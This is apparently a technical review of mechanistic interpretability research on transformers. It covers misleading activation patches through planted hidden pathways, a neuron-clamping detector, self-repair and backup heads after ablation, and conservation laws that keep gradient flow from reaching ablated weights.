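Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. These included full patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength, and several versions of DAS. One version, restricted DAS, excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the 32 directions in which activations at the site varied most. If those directions contain the genuine signal, restricted DAS can succeed only by using something else.

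Interventions can be given two labels based on what happens when the pathways are turned off. An intervention is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the resulting logit difference. It is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the expected answer but the answer flips once the pathways are off. Suppose a patch gives a logit difference of 2 in favour of the expected answer. If the difference falls to 0.5 without the pathways, the patch is pathway-dominated but still produces the expected answer. If it falls to −1, the patch is a wrong-mechanism success.

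### Why distance from natural activations is a poor guide

Liu and Chen tried to detect bad patches by measuring how far each patch moves the activation from natural ones. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest (local PCA, which Grant and colleagues had also used).

They scored each measure by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the measure gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the measure tends to score the genuine success higher.

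On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 for any model, task or pathway family. Reversing the measure wouldn't give a reliable detector either, because on the agreement task in the Pythia models both distances were close to chance.

Liu and Chen suggest that the scores fall below 0.5 because a small, ordinary-looking change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. This may be partly due to their design, in which the units activate just beyond the natural range and each standard deviation of overshoot moves the logit difference by about 3. Natural hidden pathways might need a larger change, in which case distance would work better.

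The distances looked more useful, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and tested whether the distances could identify which interventions were pathway-dominated. But researchers mostly draw conclusions from successful patches, so the lower scores for those patches alone matter more.

### Clamping the later neurons

The alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, Liu and Chen record its normal range at the last token, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile, in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the patched run, forcing every neuron to stay within its range. The score is

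HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD_natural|

where LD is the logit difference after the patch, LD_clamped is the same quantity with the neurons clamped, and the denominator is the size of a typical natural logit difference. If a patch gives a logit difference of 3, clamping reduces it to −1, and the typical natural value is 4, HPC is 4/4 = 1. The test needs no labels, and a change that has no effect on later layers always scores zero.

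The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models and two tasks, for successful interventions only. The second column gives results for Grant and colleagues' proposed procedure for checking an intervention in varied contexts. The last column gives results for a version of HPC that moves each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations before clamping.

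| Pathway family | Local-PCA distance | Grant and colleagues' procedure | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.64–0.86 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.23–0.59 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping does well on the first three families, but they favor it. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping it is the same as switching it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen define the right answer. They treat these families as a sanity check. The in-range family is the real test, and there clamping scored 0.70 or less in every case except agreement in GPT-2. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but no detector was reliably better than chance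 on gender in Qwen.

The exact scores aren't very stable. Most are averages over configurations, and when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions instead, the score for clamping fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77 on the first three families for gender in GPT-2. When they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The gap between the scores for clamping and distance remained after both changes.

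### Optimisation finds the planted pathways

A planted pathway can be the easiest way for DAS to produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. On the gender task, 81–100% of its successes were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 76% in Qwen.

Training DAS before adding the pathways didn't fully prevent this. Liu and Chen applied the resulting directions at up to four times normal strength, and on the gender task 31–77% of successes were still pathway-dominated. Restricted DAS succeeded on 8–26% of gender examples, and at least three quarters of those successes were pathway-dominated. High interchange intervention accuracy therefore doesn't show that DAS has found the mechanism the model normally uses.

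DAS used in-range pathways, which were the hardest to detect, less often. They accounted for 6–25% of its successes on gender, but 38% on agreement in Qwen. All these percentages depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the planted pathways, so they don't indicate how often DAS misleads in an ordinary model.

All of these interventions acted on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to patch. Patching there avoids the problem of a disconnected MLP direction, but the patch can still activate a hidden pathway in a later layer.

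In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS for unnatural activity in later layers, which the counterfactual latent loss doesn't penalize. On the gender task, the penalty reduced the pathway-dominated share of successes from 98.5–100% to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% of examples to 87–89%. It had much less effect on restricted DAS, where 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. The penalty can't redirect DAS to the genuine signal if DAS can't access that signal.

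### Looking for the same signs in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways and calculated the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, that share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

To give DAS more freedom, they excluded only the most variable direction at the site and the one ordinary DAS had found. Restricted DAS then succeeded on 24–33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B. None of its 2,232 successes over three tasks scored above 1. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, so success outside the main directions isn't by itself a sign of a hidden pathway.

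In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on agreement (32%) scored above 1 with one direction excluded in this way, and 47 of 155 (30%) did with four excluded. On gender the shares were 14% and 12%, each from only about 70 successes. All of these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20, where ordinary DAS had 2 such cases in 808 successes. The neurons responsible are active on natural inputs, but the patches drove them outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without a planted pathway nobody can confirm that the model reached the answer by an unnatural route. Clamping might also exaggerate the effect if other components react to it.

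The near-zero rates in unmodified models are good evidence against pathways that push individual neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against unnatural combinations of in-range values. In models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three families but at most 2.6% from the in-range family. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, it checks only every second MLP layer. Its ranges come only from the benchmark prompts, so a value it flags as unnatural might occur in other text.

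The check also doesn't settle the original dispute. The disputed patch changes neurons inside an MLP block, which writes a familiar signal to the residual stream. Later neurons could respond normally to that signal, in which case clamping them would change nothing. Since Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, their low rates can't show how often patches inside MLP blocks mislead.

### Tools with a fixed distance threshold

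Some software already labels patches as harmless or pernicious automatically. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a library for studying reward models, the networks that score answers when developers train language models on human preferences. It fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and measures a patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

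Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance, so a step of a given size from the mean gives a larger D in directions where natural activations vary little. The library flags any patch with D above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the effect is less than 10% of the original difference in reward, and pernicious otherwise.

The threshold looks far too low for activations with this many dimensions. For normally distributed activations in d dimensions, the average of D² is d. Activations in one of the models Nadaf studies have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation would have a distance of about 64, and the tool would flag almost everything.

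A better threshold wouldn't solve the problem Liu and Chen found. The effect-size rule sensibly clears patches that do nothing, but a patch that changes the answer will nearly always have a large effect, so the label for successful patches then depends only on distance. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 at identifying successes that used the wrong mechanism. Such a tool would label a genuine patch pernicious if it moved the activation far enough, and would pass a misleading patch that stayed close to natural activations. A clamping test would make fewer of these errors, although a low score would not rule out an in-range pathway.

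## Experiments on how the rest of the network responds to a loss

When an ablation barely changes a network's output, the component may have done little, or other components may have compensated for its loss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference on the indirect-object task fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, although one would expect the model to fail the task without them. The direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

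Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backups, also found that the Negative Name Movers lower the right answer's score less once the Name Movers are ablated. So a network can offset a loss by raising the right answer's score more or by lowering it less. What the ablation shows about the missing component depends on which of these happens.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they resampled the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token and compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect.

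For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because the later layers also lose an input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

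McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. A component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and the network outputs y = x + f. Ablation sets x to 0.

- With erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 before and after the ablation.
- With self-repair, f is 0 normally and u once x is gone, so y is u before and after.

The ablation has no effect with erasure, where the component never affected the output, but it also has no effect with self-repair, where the component normally supplied all of the output.

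Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes networks to develop backups. But Chinchilla has backups too, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. This makes the backups puzzling, since the model's components are never ablated in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would make backups useful then, but they have no direct evidence for this.

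### Repair by normalisation and by weaker opposition

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

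Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was erratic. The rest of the network could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and not at all for the same head on the next, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted how much damage the ablation did.

Part of the repair involves no other component. Before the unembedding, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

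Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although the ratios were so unstable that they had to cap them between 0 and 100%. How often S falls also depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, S fell in 91% of cases under resampling and in every case under zero ablation.

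Another part comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, responding to it, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They traced much of this to a few neurons in the last MLP layer, but the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

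They suspect that some self-repair is just a side effect of putting the network into a state that perhaps no input can produce. The LayerNorm effect fits this description well. But compensation also depends on what the missing component did. Gong and colleagues found other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage and changed the output distribution by a similar amount, but removing them did not activate the Backup Name Movers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a vision model, using random changes of the same size as the ablation.

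Components also often oppose each other without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The reversal grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. In OLMo 7B, it was absent early in training and had begun to appear by 21% of the way through, so the model learned it. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this kind of correction can't explain the backups in GPT-2 small.

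### Replacement values as doses

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is mostly opposition that was already present before the ablation. A single ablation can't show whether a component switches on after a loss or always responds in proportion to its input, so they changed the upstream signal in steps and measured the response at each step.

In one experiment, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer.

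Suppose a core neuron has the activation a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Any replacement value v then corresponds to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is its activation on the partner. If the neuron is at 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, the usual ablations give these doses:

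| Ablation | Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

In this example, only replacing the neuron's value with its mean removes the signal. Resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which statement the new value comes from. Zeroing the neuron pushes the signal beyond its normal value for a false statement, whether the statement is true or false. All three might be called "removing the neuron", but they are different interventions, and the size of the intervention varies from prompt to prompt. This variation may account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found when they resampled.

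To measure what a later component r contributes at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to that dose and then replaced r's activation with its activation on the partner statement. The contribution E is the resulting fall in the margin for the right verdict, so a negative E means that r was working against the right verdict. They found that

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core and γ is a fixed slope. They call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

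Their clearest counterweight in Gemma 2 9B is neuron 7088 in layer 38. Its slope is −0.727, and "own" is −0.332 for true statements and −0.103 for false ones. The fitted contributions are therefore:

| Dose to the core | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −1.06 | −0.83 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| −1 (partner's signal) | +0.40 | +0.62 |

In the normal run, the neuron lowers the margin on true statements by 1.06. When the core signal disappears, it lowers the margin by only 0.33. The neuron opposes whatever the core signals, so its effect shrinks without that signal. An ablation study would record the difference of 0.73 as repair, even though the neuron hasn't taken over the core's job.

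Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 components downstream of the cores, including neurons, output channels of attention heads, and directions in the weights. They selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. These 68 respond to the core, but not necessarily linearly, because they were tested only for slope.

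Better evidence for the line comes from doses of +½ and −½, which were left out of the fit. The typical error at these doses was 9% of a component's range, and the line explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But joining the neighbouring measurements predicted these points better, so the true responses curve slightly. The results are still good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these components.

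The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and most responses level off beyond −1. Many ordinary ablations fall outside this range. Mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 on pairs whose two activations were close together. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating Name Mover 9.6 put 40% of sentence pairs outside the range, compared with 8% for Name Mover 9.9.

The law is also hard to apply to ordinary ablations because Ahmad and colleagues give the two statements in a pair mirror-image doses. For the neuron in the example above, a dose of −2 sets the neuron to 0 on the true statement and 8 on the false one, whereas zero ablation sets it to 0 on both. They show in an appendix that when both statements get the same constant, the dose terms cancel and E equals "own" whatever the constant is. A constant can therefore release the opposition but can't turn it into support, so zero or mean ablation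 would not produce the +0.40 in the table by this measure. The dose still matters for measurements on a single prompt, such as a direct contribution to a logit.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but swapping a neuron's activation for its partner's doesn't have to, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

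### Finding heads that matter only after a loss

Gong and colleagues start from the opposite picture, in which a dormant backup becomes active after a loss. They prove that no score based only on a head's normal activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless head.

Their solution is to ablate each candidate head u twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a set S of main heads:

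score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

"Size" is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. A backup should have a small effect before the removal and a large one after it, whereas a useless head should have a small effect both times. The difference captures every interaction between u and the heads in S without testing all their combinations.

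With the three Name Movers as S, this method (conditional co-ablation) identified the eight documented backups among 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941. Ablating heads one at a time gave 0.603, and the best gradient-based method on the intact network gave 0.665. Measuring each head only after removing the Name Movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the AUROC rose to 0.983, which rules out LayerNorm as the source of the signal.

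A high score doesn't prove that a head repairs anything, so they also removed the Name Movers while holding other heads at their outputs from the intact network. Holding the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and holding the eight top-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. The score was positively correlated with measured repair in eleven of the twelve sets of heads involved in name-copying or in repeating earlier text, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a researcher to specify the main heads.

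### Repair in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated weaker opposition from other repair in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name on the indirect-object task and split the result with the identity

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference, and D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed. R, the release of suppression, is how much less the copy-suppression heads (the counterparts of the Negative Name Movers) subtract. B is the change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. The ablation in each model was adjusted to remove about 0.8 logits.

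| Model | Removed (D) | Release (R) | Other components (B) | Normalisation (N) | Fall in logit difference (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

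The three smaller models made up for the entire loss, while the three larger ones made up for a third to a half of it. The same ablation effect would therefore mean different things in different models. Compensation seems to drop abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than decline gradually, but each size had only one training run, so some of the pattern could be due to chance.

The source of the repair also varied. In the smallest model, it was mostly the release of suppression. This fits the normal size of suppression in that model, about 25% of the logit difference, compared with 5% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and use suppression to correct it. In the 1B model, release contributed nothing, and a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads.

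These figures don't show what each group of heads would do on its own. When Gupta and colleagues held that one head in the 1B model at its normal output, H rose only from −0.23 to −0.13. When they held the copy-suppression heads at their normal output too, H rose to 0.82. The suppression heads, which had seemed to play no part in the repair, apparently replaced most of it once the backup head could not respond.

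The total can also be low when the response is large. In the 12B model, attention heads supplied only 0.07 logits of net repair, but preventing 34 of them from responding raised H by 0.30. Some heads may reduce the damage while others add to it.

Networks can also repair some of the damage to heads that are still running. Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers. In the 410M model, 55% of the loss in the heads' contribution reached the output, compared with 91% in the 12B model. The strangeness of an ablated state therefore can't explain all self-repair, although rounding the weights also changes the activations.

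### Backups and counterweights in the same circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the indirect-object circuit. They changed the signal in Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven heads met their criteria, and all seven had negative slopes. They conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a coupling that was already active.

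The evidence mostly supports one of the two claims in this conclusion, that the heads respond gradually instead of switching on. Five of the seven backup heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test had reliable negative slopes, and the slopes of the other two were too close to zero to tell. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' contribution grew as they removed more of the Name Movers. However, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out heads that activate only under ablation.

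A negative slope doesn't establish the other claim, that repair consists of releasing opposition. Suppose a head contributes 0 in the intact network and 0.3 when the core signal is gone. Then own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3, so the head counts as a counterweight even though it never opposed anything. One component in Mistral has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so it contributes +0.22 in the normal run. It supports the right verdict before the loss and slightly more after it. Ahmad and colleagues call such components hybrids.

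The documented backups resemble this hybrid more than the Gemma neuron. Together they contribute +0.57 directly in the intact network, so as a group they are neither dormant nor opposed to the answer. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also copy names in ordinary text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive, the backups began copying names on this task too, so they seem to respond when the copying has not already been done.

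The strongest opposition in the circuit comes from Negative Name Mover 10.7, which had a slope of −0.886. The reliable slopes among the backups ranged from −0.018 to −0.127. This comparison may understate the backups, because Ahmad and colleagues left the third Name Mover running, whereas Gong and colleagues removed all three.

In the Pythia models, the copy-suppression heads and the backup heads also seem to respond to different inputs. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads but left it in place for the rest of the network. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, so they respond directly to the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads did not contribute more, although they had after a full ablation, so they probably respond to changes elsewhere in the network.

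"Dormant backup" and "standing counterweight" therefore describe mostly different heads, and the methods differ in which ones they can find. A suppressor whose contribution goes from −0.7 to −0.1 repairs as much as a backup that goes from 0 to 0.6, and both have negative slopes on the dose axis. But the co-ablation score depends on the size of the effect, which shrinks for the suppressor and grows for the backup, so a search for high scores will find only the backup.

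### What an ablation effect includes

Consider a network in which a main head contributes 1 to the answer, a suppressor subtracts 0.4 in response, and a backup contributes nothing. The answer's score is 0.6. Without the main head, the suppressor stops subtracting and the backup adds 0.3. The measured effect depends on which of these responses the experimenter allows:

| After ablating the main head | Score | Effect of the ablation |
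|---|---|---|
| Both responses allowed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Backup held at its normal output | 0 | 0.6 |
| Suppressor held at its normal output | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Both held at their normal outputs | −0.4 | 1.0 |

An ordinary ablation gives 0.3, which is how much this network loses when the head fails. The head's direct contribution is 1.0. I think 0.6 best describes the head's role in the trained network. That figure subtracts the suppression, which exists only as a response to the head and so is part of its normal net effect, but it doesn't subtract the backup's 0.3, which appears only after the ablation. On this view, releasing a counterweight isn't really repair, and researchers should correct for backups but not for counterweights.

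To make that correction, researchers first have to find the backups. They can ablate each candidate with the main head present and with it absent, and record the sign of each effect. In the example, ablating the backup changes the score by 0 with the main head present and by −0.3 with it absent, while ablating the suppressor changes it by +0.4 and 0 respectively. They can then ablate the main head once with the backups free to respond and once with them held at their normal outputs. Repeating the measurement at several doses shows whether the response is gradual, and fixing the normalisation factors removes the part caused by rescaling.

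Holding heads fixed has its own drawback, since it combines a missing signal with later outputs computed as if the signal were present. In the 2.8B Pythia model, the ablation removed 0.89 logits, but the logit difference fell by 1.77 when Gupta and colleagues held both the backup and copy-suppression heads fixed. The extra drop can't be part of the missing heads' direct contribution. It may come from their indirect effects or from a combination of activations that no input produces.

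## Mathematical arguments about whether training can reach ablated weights

### An ablated head as a point in weight space

Zeroing an attention head on every input has the same effect as setting its output matrix O to zero. The head's copying matrix W_OV is the product VᵀO, where V is the value matrix, which reads from the residual stream.

Some other ablations also correspond to a particular setting of the weights. If the layer has an output bias, replacing the head's output with a constant c is the same as setting O to zero and adding c to the bias. This covers mean ablation and optimal ablation, as long as the constant is the same at every position. No fixed weights would reproduce resampling, because the inserted output varies at random.

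### A quantity that gradient flow keeps constant

The simplest possible head has one weight v for reading, one weight o for writing and no attention, so f(x) = o·v·x. This is the earlier two-weight network again, so gradient flow keeps v² − o² constant. (The weights v and o change at the rates −g·o and −g·v, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product o·v.)

Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for a full attention head, VVᵀ − OOᵀ stays constant in the same way, regardless of the data. They call such a quantity a conservation law.

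Suppose v starts at 1 and o at 0.6, so v² − o² = 0.64. If the target is f(x) = 2x, a successful run must end with o·v = 2 and v² − o² still at 0.64. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give the solution for this model:

v² = (0.64 + √(0.64² + 4·2²))/2 ≈ 2.35

The trained weights are therefore v ≈ 1.53 and o ≈ 1.31. Ablation sets o to zero and leaves v at 1.53, so v² − o² becomes 2.35. Gradient flow can't reach those weights from this start, whatever the labels are.

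Training can't reach the ablated weights, but it can reach other weights that compute the same function. The weights (0.8, 0) also make the head output zero on every input, and they satisfy v² − o² = 0.64. If the target is zero, gradient flow approaches them. With squared error and inputs of mean square 1, o shrinks at the rate v²·o. Since v² can't fall below 0.64, o decays exponentially and v approaches 0.8. If the target is −2x, o has to change sign, so training passes through (0.8, 0).

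A point can also satisfy the law and still be unreachable. At (−0.8, 0), v² − o² is again 0.64, but v would have to pass through zero to get there, and v² − o² can't be positive when v is zero. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, note that the curve v² − o² = c generally has two separate branches, and a training run stays on the one where it began. The law also allows for every possible dataset, whereas a real run has one start and one dataset, so it follows a single path that misses nearly all the weights that satisfy the law.

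### Splitting the conserved matrix

In GPT-2 small, V and O each have 64 rows, one for each of the head's internal channels, and 768 columns. Let M be the 64 × 64 matrix VVᵀ − OOᵀ. Zeroing O in the trained head adds OOᵀ to M, leaving VVᵀ. This changes M unless O was already zero, so the ablated weights of any head with nonzero O violate the conservation law, regardless of where training started.

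Changing V as well doesn't always help. With O at zero, VVᵀ would have to equal M, and VVᵀ can't have negative eigenvalues. If V and O start as random matrices of the same scale, about half of M's eigenvalues are negative, so no weights with O = 0 satisfy the law. (If the entries of O start at half the size of V's or less, M will normally have only positive eigenvalues in a head of this shape, and suitable weights with O = 0 do exist.)

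The head can still be silent without O being zero. Write M = P − N, where P contains the positive eigenvalues of M and N the negative ones with their signs reversed, so that PN = 0. Then choose V and O such that

VVᵀ = P and OOᵀ = N

This satisfies the law. It also gives VᵀO = 0, because V uses only the directions in P and O uses only those in N. The head reads into some channels and writes from others, so no information passes through it. For example, let M have 0.64 and −0.64 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first channel then has reading weights of length 0.8 and writing weights of zero, and the second has the reverse.

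These are the only solutions, apart from rotations. If VᵀO = 0, then VVᵀ and OOᵀ act on perpendicular directions, which makes them the positive and negative parts of M.

This algebra, derived from the law, shows only that such weights exist. Training does reach them in one simple case, where the attention weights are fixed and squared error pushes the head's whole output towards zero. V and O then keep changing until VᵀO = 0. In a real language model, a useful head lowers the loss, so the gradient pushes its output away from zero.

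### Laws for other components

The proof assumes nothing about the rest of the network except that the loss depends on V and O only through VᵀO. Marcotte and colleagues left normalisation layers out of their analysis, but Nguyen and Montúfar prove that a component's laws carry over to any larger network that depends on the component's weights only through the function it computes. Normalisation elsewhere in the network therefore doesn't affect these laws. Rotary position encoding, which most recent language models use, changes the laws for the query and key matrices, but Tran and colleagues show that it leaves the law for VVᵀ − OOᵀ unchanged.

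Other components have different laws, and some have none:

| Component | Quantity that stays constant | Effect of zeroing the output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | VVᵀ − OOᵀ | Rises by OOᵀ |
| Group of heads that share V | VVᵀ − Σ O_i O_iᵀ | Rises by O_i O_iᵀ for the ablated head i |
| ReLU neuron | ‖output weights‖² − ‖input weights‖² | Falls by ‖output weights‖² |
| SwiGLU neuron | ‖output weights‖² − ‖ungated input weights‖² | Falls by ‖output weights‖² |
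| GELU or SiLU neuron | None | No law to break |

GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies a gate by an ungated linear signal. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, so the argument that works for its heads doesn't extend to its neurons.

When heads share V, removing one of them through training also changes the others. For example, if two single-weight heads share v = 2 and have o₁ = o₂ = 1, then v² − o₁² − o₂² = 2. Ablating the first head sets o₁ to 0 and raises this quantity to 3. For training to set o₁ to 0 while preserving the second head's product v·o₂ = 2 and keeping the quantity at 2, as the law requires, it would have to move v to about 1.80 and o₂ to about 1.11, the two weights of the second head, which ablation leaves unchanged.

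Nguyen and Montúfar also prove that the listed quantities are the only independent ones for multi-head attention, a question Marcotte and colleagues had left open. For V and O in one GPT-2 small head, these quantities give 2,080 constraints on 98,304 weights. However, the proof assumes that the matrices have full rank, which V and O can't both have when VᵀO = 0. It therefore doesn't show what happens near the weights of a silent head.

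### Weight decay, finite steps and Adam

Real training departs from gradient flow in several ways. Weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights, makes the conserved quantity shrink too. If the decay rate λ is the same for V and O, the theorem by Marcotte and colleagues gives

M(t) = M(0)·e^(−2λt)

In the one-weight example, v² − o² then falls from 0.64 towards zero. This takes it further from 2.35, its value at the ablated weights (1.53, 0), so decay alone doesn't make those weights reachable.

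Finite steps have a similar effect in this example. One step of gradient descent with learning rate τ changes v² − o² to (v² − o²)(1 − τ²g²). With τ = 0.1 and g = −1.4, the first step towards the target 2x reduces v² − o² from 0.64 to 0.627. For matrices, the change is also proportional to τ², but it can go in either direction. Marcotte and colleagues show that, if the gradients stay bounded, the expected drift after k steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is at most proportional to τ²k. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound.

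This bound gives less assurance at high learning rates. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained small two-layer networks on synthetic data and found that drift grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate. At the edge of stability, where the steps are almost too large for gradient descent to settle, the paper reports a 5,500-fold increase in drift.

Nguyen and Montúfar tested the law in a small language model with six layers and six heads per layer, trained on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of plain SGD. As a control, they tracked VVᵀ + OOᵀ, which is not conserved. In most layers VVᵀ − OOᵀ drifted much less than the control, but in two layers this was true only for the first 5,000 steps. The model learned to write recognisable words and dialogue, so its weights did change during training.

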